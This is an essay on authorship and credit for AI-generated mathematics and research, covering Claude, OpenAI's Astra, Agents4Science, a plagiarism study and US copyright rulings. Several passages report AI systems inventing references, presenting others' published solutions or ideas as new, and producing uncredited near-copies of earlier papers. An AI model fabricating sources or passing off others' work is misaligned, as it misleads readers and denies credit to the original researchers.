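In August 2026, Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, published a result that it presented as "Claude's paper". The paper concerns the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved, which states that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of them do, and Claude's proof raised that figure to 67.2%.

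Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself and left the mathematical choices to the model. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, other instances of the model working on parts of the task. His messages were mostly encouragement, such as "keep going" or "believe in yourself". According to Anthropic, Claude offered to write the paper without being asked and recommended that a human number theorist check it.

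No human involved seems to qualify as this paper's author. Sumner supplied the problem and encouragement, but he probably couldn't answer a number theorist's questions about the proof. Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, two mathematicians at Anthropic, validated the argument and wrote a shorter account of it for experts, so they acted more like referees. Eric Easley worked with Claude on the Lean version. If the byline has to name whoever devised the argument, Claude is the only candidate.

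Harris would object that an author has to intend to be one. He imagines a pile of blocks that falls over and by chance spells out a proof, and points out that nobody would call the blocks its author. The comparison isn't very close, because Claude did not find its proof by accident. Its subagents searched for counterexamples, re-proved the result from scratch, and downloaded 54 papers to check that nobody had found it already. It is hard to say whether any of this amounts to intention, and an editor could not be expected to decide that for each submission.

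Harris thinks authorship is a political choice, so his case does not depend on intention. A reader replied in the comments at Silicon Reckoner that some words have settled meanings. The reader argued that nobody had to vote on whether a robot can fall, and that it would be illogical to deny authorship to an AI that proves a theorem and writes an original paper about it. But "author" has at least two settled meanings in science, the one who composed the work and the one who answers for it, and a model fits only the first.

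In the same discussion, Harris compared the model to the train that had taken him from New York to Philadelphia. The train did most of the work, he wrote, yet nobody suggested that he should have paid his fare to it. The analogy gives a reason to leave the model off the byline, because credit is supposed to reward and encourage people, and it does neither for a train. But a passenger can't claim to have walked, so the analogy gives no reason to credit the user with what the model did.

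The computer scientist Donald Knuth found another way to acknowledge a model. He had worked for weeks on an open problem in graph theory without success when Claude Opus 4.6 solved it in an hour. Knuth wrote the formal proof, generalised the result, and named the paper after Claude, according to Schiele (2026) in *Don Knuth names his latest work after Claude.ai*. Readers learn of the model's part straight away, and the byline is still true because Knuth, unlike Sumner, did a good deal of the mathematics.

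Copyright law doesn't prevent anyone from putting a model's name on a paper. US courts refused to let the inventor Stephen Thaler register a copyright with his machine as the author, but a byline isn't a claim to copyright.

### The model as a co-author

If the model is listed beside human co-authors, the byline still includes a person who can answer for the paper. Listing it could also make researchers more candid about their use of AI. The organisers of Agents4Science, an online conference held on 22 October 2025, argued that bans on AI authors encourage researchers to hide or play down what AI did. Their *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025) describes Agents4Science as the first conference to require AI authors.

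Under its published rules, Agents4Science required the AI to be the equivalent of a sole first author. The AI was expected to do the coding, figures and writing. Humans could offer ideas, check output and give feedback if they documented what they did. The organisers also welcomed papers with no human input.

*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers received 315 submissions and rejected 62 as incomplete. Three language models reviewed the rest, human experts read the 79 with the highest scores, and the organisers accepted 48. Authors had to estimate the AI's share of the work at each of four stages: forming the hypothesis, designing and running the experiment, analysing the data, and writing.

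| What authors reported | Complete submissions | Accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| AI did at least 95% of the work at every stage | 23.3% | 14.9% |
| AI did at least half of the work at every stage | 56.7% | 55.3% |

On these figures, the organisers accepted roughly one in eight of the papers in which AI did nearly all the work, and about one in five of the others. They took this as a sign that better papers tended to involve more human work. That may be right, but only about seven accepted papers are in the first group, the authors estimated their own shares of the work, and the second row hardly changes.

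The references were worse. The organisers' software searched the web for every cited work, and in 142 of the 253 complete submissions there was at least one it couldn't find. Some of these works were probably real, but authors themselves complained that models had invented many references or cited works with little relevance. An author that makes up sources can't be relied on to credit predecessors. Adding a human co-author doesn't solve this unless the human checks the references.

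The AI authors also tended to be left out of the credits once the papers were accepted. All 48 papers listed a model as first author. But the programme that Agents4Science (2025) posted credits one of the three best papers, on simulated job markets, to four people, and Bianchi and colleagues cite it by the first of them, Silvia Terragni. The omission may only reflect how the submission system recorded names. Even so, a reader who follows the citation would not learn that the paper's first author was an AI.

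Other organisers have followed. UChicago reported that a Beijing conference on AI scientists invited papers with AI authors or co-authors. The Conference for AI Scientists (CAISc), planned for July 2026, had looser rules than Agents4Science. According to its *Call For Papers* (2026), a paper qualified if its primary author was an AI system or if AI had supported a significant portion of the work. Authors had to fill in separate checklists on what the AI did, where humans intervened, and who was accountable. Three papers were each to receive $2,000 in Claude credits, with support from Anthropic.

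The useful part of these experiments was the checklist. A declaration that AI did more than 95% of the analysis but less than half of the design gives a reader far more information than "GPT-5" in a list of names. Bianchi and colleagues recommend that journals adopt such a declaration, which would let researchers report what AI did without making it a co-author.

### The company as the author

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI said this was the first time AI had autonomously solved a prominent open problem central to a field of mathematics. The technical paper listed "OpenAI" as its only author.

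In *Two Erdős Problems on Points in the Plane and AI* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Bill Gasarch noted that there were no human co-authors. He thought that perhaps three people at the company should have been the authors: Lijie Chen, who had used the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, who had checked the proof. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected in a comment that making a model that can produce such a result takes a great deal of work, so it was inappropriate to single out the people "at the end of the funnel". Gasarch deferred to him.

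Bubeck's argument is better than it may first appear. Chen gave the model a prompt, and another commenter said even the prompt was AI-generated. The work of the people who built the model is more likely than Chen's to explain why it could solve the problem when earlier models could not. By that standard, the three names would have been misleading too.

Fortnow agreed with Bubeck about this paper and, in Computational Complexity, compared it to the paper confirming the Higgs boson, which has only "ATLAS Collaboration" on the author line and lists nearly 3,000 people at the end. He thought OpenAI should likewise list everyone who worked on the model if it published its paper, and name a corresponding author to deal with conflicts of interest and licences. A company's staff can handle those matters, so the Committee on Publication Ethics' legal objection to AI authors doesn't apply to a company.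 But the Association for Computing Machinery bans collective authorship, so OpenAI would have to name people as authors to publish in that association's journals.

The list of names at the end matters, and physicists have argued for decades about who belongs on theirs. Harris recounts some of their rules, drawing on work by the historian Peter Galison. In 1988 the SLD collaboration at Stanford decided to list all its physicists as authors on every physics paper, and its engineers as well on the first. In 1994 the DØ experiment at Fermilab required authors to put in twelve hours a week. These rules support Bubeck, because they credit people who built the apparatus and never touched the final analysis. But if the byline is just "OpenAI", an engineer who spent a year on the model can't point to her name on the paper when she applies for a job, as someone on DØ could.

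Within about a month, other mathematicians had variously credited the result to the model, its users and its maker. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon and colleagues, 2026) attributed it to "an internal model at OpenAI". Will Sawin, one of that paper's nine authors, improved the result in his own paper, *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026), where he credited a team at OpenAI and named Chen, Sellke and Sawhney. A later paper, *Algorithmic exploration of the unit distance problem in the rational plane* (2026), simply has "OpenAI" in its reference list.

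Fortnow holds that a model becomes a tool once its maker releases it, which limits the company's claim. Astra was an internal model when it produced the ten results, so on his view OpenAI could sign them. A mathematician who later got an eleventh result from the released version could sign it herself. The limit looks arbitrary at first, because she may have done no more than OpenAI's staff did.

The distinction makes more sense if authorship depends on contributing to a particular result. Before release, the company chooses the problem, runs the model and checks the answer, and nobody else can do any of it. Afterwards it supplies the same product to everyone and usually doesn't know what they are working on. Scientists treat instruments similarly. Someone who builds a new microscope and uses it to make a discovery is an author of the paper, but the manufacturer of a microscope that any laboratory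 can buy is not. Fortnow's rule settles the company's claim to authorship but not the user's, because releasing the model gives her no larger part in devising the proof.

### Blame and publicity

A company byline makes it easier to collect praise than to assign blame. In Silicon Reckoner, Harris quoted a message from someone who helped write the Leiden Declaration, who called it "very clever and extremely political" of OpenAI's staff to take all the responsibility and no credit. The staff may take no credit, but the company gets plenty, since it owns the system they praise. And if a paper turns out to be careless, it's unclear whose career suffers. arXiv can bar a person from submitting for a year, but barring a company with thousands of employees would mostly punish people who had nothing to do with the paper.

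The reply is that OpenAI explicitly accepted responsibility, though only for correctness, and that a large company has more reputation to lose than most mathematicians. Correctness is the easy part when Lean has checked the proofs, and authors also have to cite their predecessors. Harris wrote in the comments on his blog that someone had alerted him to an "abusive failure to cite a relevant reference" in the first of the ten problems, which concerns how densely spheres can be packed. OpenAI didn't say in its statement who is responsible for that sort of fault. The company could easily fix this by naming a person responsible for the citations in each paper.

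Other critics see the byline as advertising. One commenter on Fortnow's post called the decision not to list humans deceptive marketing ahead of OpenAI's public share sale. The Next Web made a milder point about a later result, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, noting that presenting it as evidence of the models' progress had commercial value while the company was preparing to go public. Harris suspects that OpenAI hopes one of its models will win something like a Fields Medal. OpenAI declined to claim the million-dollar Millennium Prize for the Navier–Stokes result, but that sum matters little to a company of its size.

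A commercial motive doesn't make a byline false. Gowers also points out that when companies exaggerate their results, plenty of people publicly correct them. But outsiders can correct only what they can check. Alon and colleagues could confirm from the unit distance proof that it worked, but not how many attempts had failed or how heavily staff had steered the model. OpenAI published an abridged version of the model's reasoning. The detailed transcripts that Anthropic released with Claude's paper are much better evidence for a claim that the model worked alone.

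OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the proof as "produced by an internal OpenAI system", but it also describes a fair amount of steering by staff. They told different groups of agents to aim for a proof or a disproof, moved agents over from other problems when this one looked promising, and gave them the system's solution to a related problem. They also guided the successful group by using another AI tool to collect the groups' best insights and pass them on. None of this means that a human devised the proof. But the human role was larger than it was for the unit distance problem, and a byline that names only the system can't show that difference.

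OpenAI may not apply its own principle very strictly either. According to Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, the company offered to let Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician working on related questions, author a paper about its system's result. About a month earlier, it had warned against claiming human authorship for machine proofs. Perhaps there is no contradiction, since Cao and Zhu wrote a paper about a proof whose discovery they credited to others. OpenAI would then have to accept, as most journals already do, that a human can author a paper whose central argument came from a machine, as long as the paper says so.

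### The people behind the system

The Leiden group's complaint that AI can obscure human labour applies to any of these bylines. A model learned its mathematics from people, and "Claude" or "OpenAI" on the author line doesn't identify them. Fortnow would credit them through citations, and he notes that the unit distance paper has a healthy reference section. A human byline wouldn't name those people either. Anthropic announced that Claude combined results by Aryan and by Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh with work by Bombieri, and it could have said the same if Sumner's name had been on the paper.

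So the objection favours human authors less than it might seem to. But putting a famous name on the byline may still do harm that the references can't undo, because Merton's Matthew effect probably applies here too. Claude and OpenAI are far better known than almost any number theorist, and people who hear that Claude raised the bound to 67.2% are unlikely to look up whose results it combined.

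## The view that the people whose work was combined are owed more credit

Some mathematicians think the people whose earlier work was used get too little credit, whether the byline names the user, the model or the company. A model can return other people's ideas without naming their sources, so a paper based on its output may lack citations that a careful human would have included. The company then announces the result as the machine's own work, and far more people read the announcement than the paper.

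The ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026 drew both complaints. In its sphere-packing paper, OpenAI failed to cite earlier work that used one of the proof's main tools. In its group theory paper, it cited the work it relied on, but its announcement gave the impression that nobody had made any earlier progress.

### The missing citation in sphere packing

The sphere-packing problem asks how much of space identical balls can fill without overlapping. In most high dimensions nobody knows the answer, so mathematicians prove upper limits. In 1978 Kabatianskii and Levenshtein showed that in $d$ dimensions the balls fill at most a fraction of about $2^{-0.5991d}$. Astra's proof lowers this to about $2^{-0.6044d}$. In 1,000 dimensions, the new limit is roughly 40 times smaller, ignoring lower-order terms.

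The proof uses a method due to Gorbachev and, independently, to Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies. One looks for a function $f$ that is never positive at distance 1 or more from the origin, and whose Fourier transform $\hat f$ (a description of the function as a sum of waves) is never negative. Every such function with $\hat f(0) > 0$ gives an upper limit on the density $\Delta_d$:

$$\Delta_d \le \frac{v_d}{2^d}\cdot\frac{f(0)}{\hat f(0)}$$

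Here $v_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1. The open question was how low this limit could go in high dimensions. Cohn and four colleagues had conjectured the answer in 2020, and Astra proved their conjecture.

It's hard to control $f$ and $\hat f$ at the same time, because changing one changes the other. Astra handled this with the Mellin transform, which rewrites a function $g$ of the distance $r$ as $Mg(z)=\int_0^\infty g(r)\,r^{z-1}\,dr$. For such functions,

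$$M\hat g(z)=\pi^{d/2-z}\,\frac{\Gamma(z/2)}{\Gamma((d-z)/2)}\,Mg(d-z),$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. So taking a Fourier transform amounts to replacing $z$ with $d-z$ and multiplying by a known factor. Astra used this first to show that no function can beat a certain limit, and then to build functions that approach it.

Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, wrote in *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?* (2026) that OpenAI had presented the use of the Mellin transform on Cohn–Elkies functions as its first new idea. He said the idea appears prominently in Section 5 of a 2016 paper he wrote with a collaborator. That paper was the first hit when he searched Google for "Cohn Elkies Mellin Transform", though an hour later OpenAI's own paper ranked above it.

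Miller told a reporter that the failure to credit earlier work looked systematic and "points to research misconduct". The Scientific American article is headlined *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, but Miller is the only mathematician it quotes as making that charge.

He is right about the citation. OpenAI's manuscript of 1 August cites two other papers that Miller co-wrote but not the one from 2016. *How the Ideas Came Together*, the OpenAI document Miller was reading, also leaves it out and cites only reference works for the Mellin step.

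Those reference works also count in OpenAI's favour. The company didn't claim to have invented the formula, which it called standard and attributed to a textbook and a handbook. It failed to credit the idea of using the formula on this kind of function. That idea is much smaller than the theorem, and Miller said he was deeply impressed by the result as a whole. Still, the proof depends on the idea throughout. The Leiden Declaration asks mathematicians to make an active effort to find their sources, and one web search would have been enough to find this one.

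*How the Ideas Came Together* has another weakness as a guide to sources. OpenAI had a model write it by reading Astra's original reasoning and reconstructing how each proof developed. In this account, each idea tends to follow from the difficulty before it, so readers can easily forget that some came from other people's papers.

The manuscript can also make credit hard to assign, because a reader who can't tell which steps are new will struggle to tell which ones need a citation. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen criticised the chapter on quantum games, a subject on which OpenAI cites one of his theorems. He found long stretches of routine set-up, with the main new idea buried deep in the paper and introduced as if it were obvious.

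### The non-sofic group

In mathematics, a group is a collection of operations, such as the rotations of a cube, that one can combine and undo. A group is called sofic if shuffles of finitely many objects can approximate any finite part of its multiplication table as closely as one likes. Mikhail Gromov introduced the notion in 1999, and Benjamin Weiss later asked whether every countable group is sofic. For more than 25 years, nobody found a countable group that was not sofic.

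Astra found one by joining two theorems. The Rényi Institute (2026) in Budapest, where one of the predecessors works, explained how the argument goes:

1. Gábor Kun, in a paper first posted in 2016, studied the finite networks that approximate a group with "property (T)", a kind of rigidity. He proved that after a negligible change they split into expanders, which are networks with no weak points where a few cuts would separate a large piece.
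2. Kun and Andreas Thom, in 2019, considered a good enough approximation that sits on a single expander. They proved that any group commuting with the rigid one must then have strong finite approximations of its own.
3. Kun's theorem produces many separate expanders, while the Kun–Thom theorem needs just one. Astra devised a way to match the pieces and extract a single expander that works.
4. Astra then arranged for the commuting group to be a copy of Thompson's group V, which has no such finite approximations. If the whole group were sofic, this would be a contradiction, so it isn't sofic.

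Thom, who teaches in Dresden, called the argument "creative and at the same time elementary" on the website MathOverflow.

Scientific American reported that OpenAI hadn't properly cited the earlier ideas for either result. That is too harsh on the group theory paper. OpenAI cited both predecessors' papers, and according to the Rényi Institute, the manuscript names them as the two main inputs to this part of the proof. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, told the magazine that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best with attribution.

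He complained that the announcement had originally described the ten problems as having "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". An ordinary reader would have concluded that the field was stuck, but within that decade Kun and Thom had proved most of what the construction needed. One could still defend the wording literally, since nobody had produced a non-sofic group or proved that there were none.

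OpenAI removed the sentence within days. In the amended version, OpenAI describes each result as resolving a long-standing open problem or making substantial progress on one, but still doesn't mention Kun or Thom. A spokesperson told Scientific American that the company was meeting "the same standards generally expected of human mathematicians" and planned small updates to the paper that week. That claim went further than the announcement, where OpenAI had accepted responsibility only for correctness. On 16 August, Miller added to his statement that he had still received no reply.

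The $2,000 price also makes the predecessors' share look smaller than it was. That figure, about $200 a result, covers only the text Astra generated to find the solutions, priced at the rates for Sol, another OpenAI model. It excludes the cost of training Astra, the staff time spent on the manuscripts, and the money universities and research institutes spent on the earlier theorems. The last step to a non-sofic group was cheap partly because those institutions had already paid for the earlier steps.

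In September Thom raised a more serious question. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*OpenAI再爆惊天丑闻，窃走20年成果，顶级数学家怒了*, 2026), he and a colleague had spent months discussing unpublished work with ChatGPT, including a matching problem that sounds like the one Astra solved. Thom asked OpenAI whether the conversations had gone into Astra's training data, and whether Astra could look them up while it worked. Mark Sellke replied for the company in one line that this had not happened.

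Thom found it suspicious that Astra had chosen his approach, because most experts had preferred others. The two published papers could explain that choice. They don't contain the matching step, but anyone who compares the two theorems can see that such a step is missing, so Astra may well have found it unaided. Outsiders can't tell without OpenAI's records. If Astra used the conversations, Kun and Thom would be owed more than a citation to their old papers, since part of the new step could be theirs.

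The people whose earlier work was combined could at least compete to produce the results that followed. MathWorld, an online encyclopedia of mathematics, lists papers by Fournier-Facio and by Kun and Thom, all posted by 20 August, that construct further non-sofic groups.

### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

OpenAI had already had to withdraw a claim the year before. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then its vice president for science, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdös problems", but the model had found those solutions in the published literature. *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025) described the model as passing off other people's answers as its own, and Weil deleted the post.

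Weil seems more to blame than GPT-5. Finding papers that most people have overlooked is one of the more useful things a model can do for earlier researchers, and Futurism's *Do the Math*, though scornful of the claim, accepted that some scientists use AI this way. The mistake was also easy to correct because each solution was a complete published answer. A single borrowed step in a long new proof is much harder to notice.

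### The Gauss formalisation

Predecessors can also get too little credit when everyone knows who they are. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska solved the sphere-packing problem in eight dimensions. In March 2024 she and a student, Sidharth Hariharan, began translating her proof into Lean. Their team broke the argument into small tasks, wrote a detailed plan called a blueprint, and opened the project to volunteers in the summer of 2025.

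A start-up called Math, Inc. contributed some pieces that autumn and then went quiet. In February 2026 its AI system, Gauss, finished the formalization in five days. Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues report in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (2026) that Gauss worked directly from the team's blueprint and code, and expanded the project from about 20,000 lines to 80,000.

Hariharan and his colleagues had spent two years on the formalisation, and the news surprised them. "It was our project," he said in Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work*. The team had set aside part of the work for an undergraduate's thesis. In *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, Avigad (2026) wrote that the participants, mostly early in their careers, worried that the company would advertise the result as a success for AI alone, and worried even more that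 it would declare the project finished. The project was meant to improve understanding of Viazovska's theorem, which nobody had doubted, and to build a library that others could reuse. Once somebody had taken the credit for completing the proof, tidying 80,000 lines of repetitive code would bring little reward.

Math, Inc. handled the credit fairly well once the team objected. It consulted the project leaders about its announcements, and its *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026) says in its opening that "we have helped formally verify" the result. The company's Auguste Poiroux admitted that in the excitement they hadn't fully considered the consequences, and he later wrote the project's paper with Hariharan's team. The company has also promised to help clean up the code.

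So the company gave up very little by attributing the work properly. But attribution couldn't restore the chance for Hariharan's team to finish what they had started, and the priority rule has never protected that chance. Anyone may complete a programme that someone else has published, as Perelman did with Hamilton's.

### An experiment on copied ideas

In all these cases, somebody happened to recognise the earlier work. Gupta and Pruthi (2025) searched for such earlier work systematically in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*. They gave 13 experts on language technology 50 research documents written by language models and told them to assume each was plagiarised and look for its source.

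Of the 50 documents, 36 were new research proposals. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate five on each of 12 topics, and an expert on each topic chose three to examine. The other 14 were examples that earlier research teams had chosen to showcase: four proposals, and ten papers by a system called The AI Scientist.

| Score | Meaning | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The method matches one or two earlier papers point for point | 9 |
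| 4 | Much of the method mixes two or three earlier works | 9 |
| 3 | Decent similarity, but no exact match to a few papers | 16 |
| 2 | Very slight resemblance | 14 |
| 1 | Completely original | 2 |

Gupta and Pruthi counted scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism. When an expert gave either score, they emailed the source paper's authors and adjusted the score if those authors disagreed. The authors confirmed 12 cases, or 24% of the documents. Including cases in which the authors couldn't be reached raises the figure to 36%. Five of the 12 cases came from the 14 showcased examples.

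One showcased proposal described a way to measure a language model's uncertainty. It followed a published paper step by step but used new names, such as "resonance graph" for what the paper called a weighted adjacency matrix. Reviewers in an earlier study had missed this and rated proposals from the same generator as more novel, on average, than ones written by people. They were asked to judge novelty and had no particular reason to look for copying.

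Software didn't do much better. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. A model shown the original alongside the disguised version recognised the match about 89% of the time. When models had to find the original through an academic search engine, the rate fell to 51% for Claude and 69% for GPT-4o. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, detected none of the 36 it was given. A researcher could not have relied on any of these tools to meet her duty to cite, though newer ones may be better.

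The 24% figure can't show that models copy more than people do, because the experts didn't examine any human proposals. People also propose things that somebody has already done, and a suspicious expert might catch a fair number of them. Suspicion can also raise scores. In four cases the source authors lowered the expert's score by at least two points, though they may have their own bias, since they could be inclined to see their work in other people's. On the other hand, the experts had limited time, so they probably missed some sources. The study covers only one field and a model from 2024.

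A score of 4 describes recombination, and many respectable human papers would fit that description. Gupta and Pruthi considered these documents plagiarism because they didn't credit their sources. Asking the model for citations didn't solve the problem in the few cases the researchers tried. It mostly cited a handful of well-known papers, another example of Merton's Matthew effect.

### Whether plagiarism requires intent

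Cao and Zhu didn't mean to take credit for Kleiner and Lott's argument, but they still had to publish an erratum. A predecessor is owed a citation whatever the writer intended, although punishment usually depends on intent. US federal rules, for instance, treat plagiarism as research misconduct only if someone committed it intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.

This makes it hard to bring a charge of "misconduct" over a model's output. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the mathematicians who examined OpenAI's unit distance proof in May, said they had found very similar ideas in the literature that the proof didn't credit. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, she said that if a human had known those results and not credited them, "that would be professional malpractice". Her condition is hard to apply to a model, because a model may have trained on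 a paper without being able to recall it as a source, and nobody has shown that it intends to deceive anyone.

The people who publish the proof should be judged differently, since they can check whether it credits earlier work. Miller seems undecided about their intent. He told Scientific American that OpenAI was overriding other people's work "in a deliberate way", but in his own statement he hoped the explanation was that the model couldn't find the right citations. Carelessness seems more likely than deceit, because people trying to hide their sources probably wouldn't have cited two of Miller's other papers or named Kun's and Thom's theorems as principal inputs. But Wood's remarks in May had already alerted OpenAI to the problem, and the more often a company repeats a fault that a web search would catch, the more reasonable it is to call the company reckless.

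Miller also asked what could explain the similarity between the two texts other than training on his paper. Astra may have started from the textbook formula and worked out the application itself. The texts alone can't show which happened, and whether anyone can trace an idea back through a model's training is a harder question. If Astra rediscovered the step, the charge of plagiarism is much weaker, but OpenAI still owes Miller the citation, because scholars cite whoever published an idea first even if they reached it on their own.

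### Whether a citation is enough

Fortnow would give predecessors a citation but not authorship, which seems right for Kun and Thom. As authors, they would have had to approve and answer for a proof they hadn't seen. They also hadn't thought of the step that finished it, unless Thom's suspicion about his conversations is correct.

But a citation helps the person cited only if people notice it. In *The Leiden Declaration*, Bachman points out that a mathematician may spend years on one theorem and get nothing directly except a line on a CV. The real rewards, such as jobs, grants and invitations, come later and depend on other people giving credit. A citation deep inside a 249-page manuscript does little for a predecessor if everyone outside the field hears only that Astra solved the problem. It would help if the company also named the main predecessors in its announcement, which would take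 one sentence. Anthropic did this when it announced Claude's result on the Riemann hypothesis.

Bachman, a mathematician, raises a problem that better announcements wouldn't solve. Mathematicians normally cite the work they use directly, not the work behind it. If a hundred papers use the existence of a non-sofic group, they will cite OpenAI, and few will have reason to mention Kun. People who complete a result have always drawn later citations away from their predecessors in this way, but AI systems could make it happen much faster. By August, OpenAI could list five papers that built on its unit distance result from May. Bachman expects machine-made proofs to multiply faster than human ones, so he thinks some dilution of credit may be unavoidable whatever the developers do.

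He also doubts that preventing the loss of credit should be the priority. In his view, the Leiden group's complaint about systems that draw on the "mathematical commons" risks putting credit for individuals ahead of progress. He argues that one could instead see proven mathematics as a product of humanity, and that using all of it to find more is what it is for, though individuals may lose credit as a result.

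This is a good reply to anyone who thinks predecessors own their theorems. Kun published his so that other people could use it, and he has no right to be asked first. But it is a much weaker argument against crediting him. By Merton's reasoning, researchers contribute results to the commons in return for recognition, so using those results without giving recognition breaks the bargain. Attribution also doesn't usually slow anyone down, and OpenAI could have cited the 2016 paper in one line. Bachman agrees that developers must fix missing citations of this kind.

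His actual disagreement with the Leiden group is about cases where attribution takes a lot of work. Finding the origin of every idea in a long machine-made proof might take experts months. The Declaration asks mathematicians to consider whether its values are worth delaying results, while Bachman worries more about losing the progress. Publishing promptly and stating which steps nobody has been able to attribute, as the Declaration also allows, would give both sides most of what they want.

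The case for giving predecessors more credit may become harder to make as AI systems improve. If machines prove most new theorems, mathematics will depend less on rewarding people for proving them, and the argument from incentives will be much weaker. The argument from fairness would remain, at least for people like Kun and Thom, who published their work when mathematicians expected recognition in return.

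## The view that work made by a machine has no author

Under US copyright law, a text or picture has no author and no owner if no human shaped its wording or look, so anyone may copy, sell or rewrite it. Lawyers call this rule the human authorship requirement. The arguments for crediting users, companies or predecessors all assume, by contrast, that somebody deserves the credit.

The human-authorship requirement matters less for a theorem than for a story or a picture, since nobody can own a theorem, but it does affect the write-up. If a mathematician publishes a proof exactly as a model wrote it, a rival can reprint the text word for word without infringing any copyright of hers. Many journals ask authors to transfer their copyright, and she would have none to transfer. She would keep any credit she had for the discovery.

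(A picture that nobody owns can still infringe somebody else's copyright if it copies an earlier picture closely enough.)

### Why the law asks for a human

The US Constitution lets Congress give authors exclusive rights in order to promote progress. The D.C. Circuit's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the leading decision on machine authorship, describes copyright as an incentive rather than a reward for being an author. Books take effort to write and are cheap to copy, so fewer people would write them if anyone could sell copies immediately. A machine doesn't need this incentive, because it will produce the same picture with or without copyright protection.

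One reply is that the people who pay for the computing, try the prompts, and pick and advertise the results do respond to incentives. A publisher may not want to spend money on an illustrated book if a competitor can lawfully sell the same pictures the next day. Jason Allen, for example, won a prize at the Colorado State Fair with an image he made in the AI system Midjourney. IPWatchdog's *Author of AI-Generated Work Rejected by Copyright Office Says Lack of Protection* (2024) reports that he told a court that copying had "crushed" his ability to make money from the work.

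The US Copyright Office, which registers copyrights and advises Congress, considered this argument when it asked the public about AI in 2023. It received more than 10,000 comments, about half of them on whether copyright should cover AI output. Some people predicted that protection would lead to more works, while others feared that large amounts of machine-made material would give humans less reason to create. The Office concluded in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) that nobody had made the case for extending copyright to such material or for creating a separate right.

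That seems reasonable for material that costs almost nothing to generate. The incentive argument is stronger for expensive projects, but those usually involve people who write, edit and arrange, and copyright protects what they contribute. A studio that generates the backgrounds of a film still owns its screenplay. People like Allen, who put a lot of work into getting one image from a machine, lose the most.

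A more serious objection is that the rule gives people a reason to hide their use of AI. An applicant who doesn't mention AI may get a registration covering the whole work, while one who discloses it gets less. Allen's application named him as the only author and didn't mention AI. The Copyright Office found out because the prize had made the national news. Most applications get no news coverage, and the Office examines about half a million a year, according to its *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

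Applicants who stay silent take a risk, because a court can disregard a registration if the applicant knowingly gave false information that would have led the Office to refuse it. In 2023 a federal court in New Mexico invalidated a registration because the claimant had knowingly failed to exclude material that somebody else created. But the person accused of copying has to find out about the omission first, which is hard when the only evidence is in the claimant's chat history. Journals have a similar problem with authors who don't disclose AI use.

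### Thaler v. Perlmutter

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, built a system he called the Creativity Machine, which made a picture titled "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". In May 2019 he applied to register the picture. He listed the machine as its author and himself as its owner, and wrote that the machine had created it autonomously.

The Copyright Office refused to register the picture because no human had created it. Thaler asked it to reconsider. He agreed that the picture "lacks traditional human authorship" but argued that the requirement was unlawful. He also argued that he owned the picture as the machine's employer, since US law treats an employer as the author of what its staff make at work. The Office's Review Board turned him down in 2022, partly because he had no contract with the machine.

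Thaler did not argue that he had instructed and directed the machine himself until he sued. In August 2023 the district court held that he had raised this too late, having told the Copyright Office the opposite. The court called human authorship "a bedrock requirement of copyright" and upheld the Office's refusal to register the work.

The appeals court agreed on 18 March 2025. Judge Patricia Millett relied mainly on the Copyright Act of 1976, which doesn't define "author" but makes little sense if an author can be a machine. Copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. The Act gives certain rights to an author's widow or widower, requires a signature to transfer ownership, and defines joint authors by their intentions. It also repeatedly refers to machines, always as tools.

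None of these provisions is decisive alone, as the D.C. Circuit acknowledged. Many authors have no children, and in the nineteenth century married women could be authors even though the law often barred them from owning the copyright. The court relied on the provisions together, and on the fact that the Copyright Office had already adopted the human authorship requirement when Congress passed the Act.

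Thaler's best point was that companies can count as authors. The court answered that the Act says an employer is "considered the author", which suggests that Congress knew the employer wasn't really the author. A human employee still has to create the work before the law can treat the company as its author.

This is a convincing reading of the statute. It doesn't tell us whether the rule is a good one, and Millett left that to Congress. She also left three questions open:

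- whether the Constitution itself requires a human author, which would prevent Congress from changing the rule by ordinary legislation;
- whether Thaler was the author because he had made and used the machine;
- how much a person has to contribute when she uses AI and names herself as the author.

The last of these affects far more people than Thaler's own case. Hardly anyone lists a machine as the author, and the court said that people may copyright work they make with AI's help. Wolters Kluwer's commentary *Thaler v. Perlmutter* is favorable to the ruling but describes its likely practical effect as "thin".

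The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026 (Mills 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*). The refusal leaves the decision in place but doesn't mean the justices agree with it. Courts elsewhere in the country could still disagree, though none has. Courts also ruled against nonhuman authorship in earlier cases about a monkey's photographs, a wildflower garden and a book attributed to spirits.

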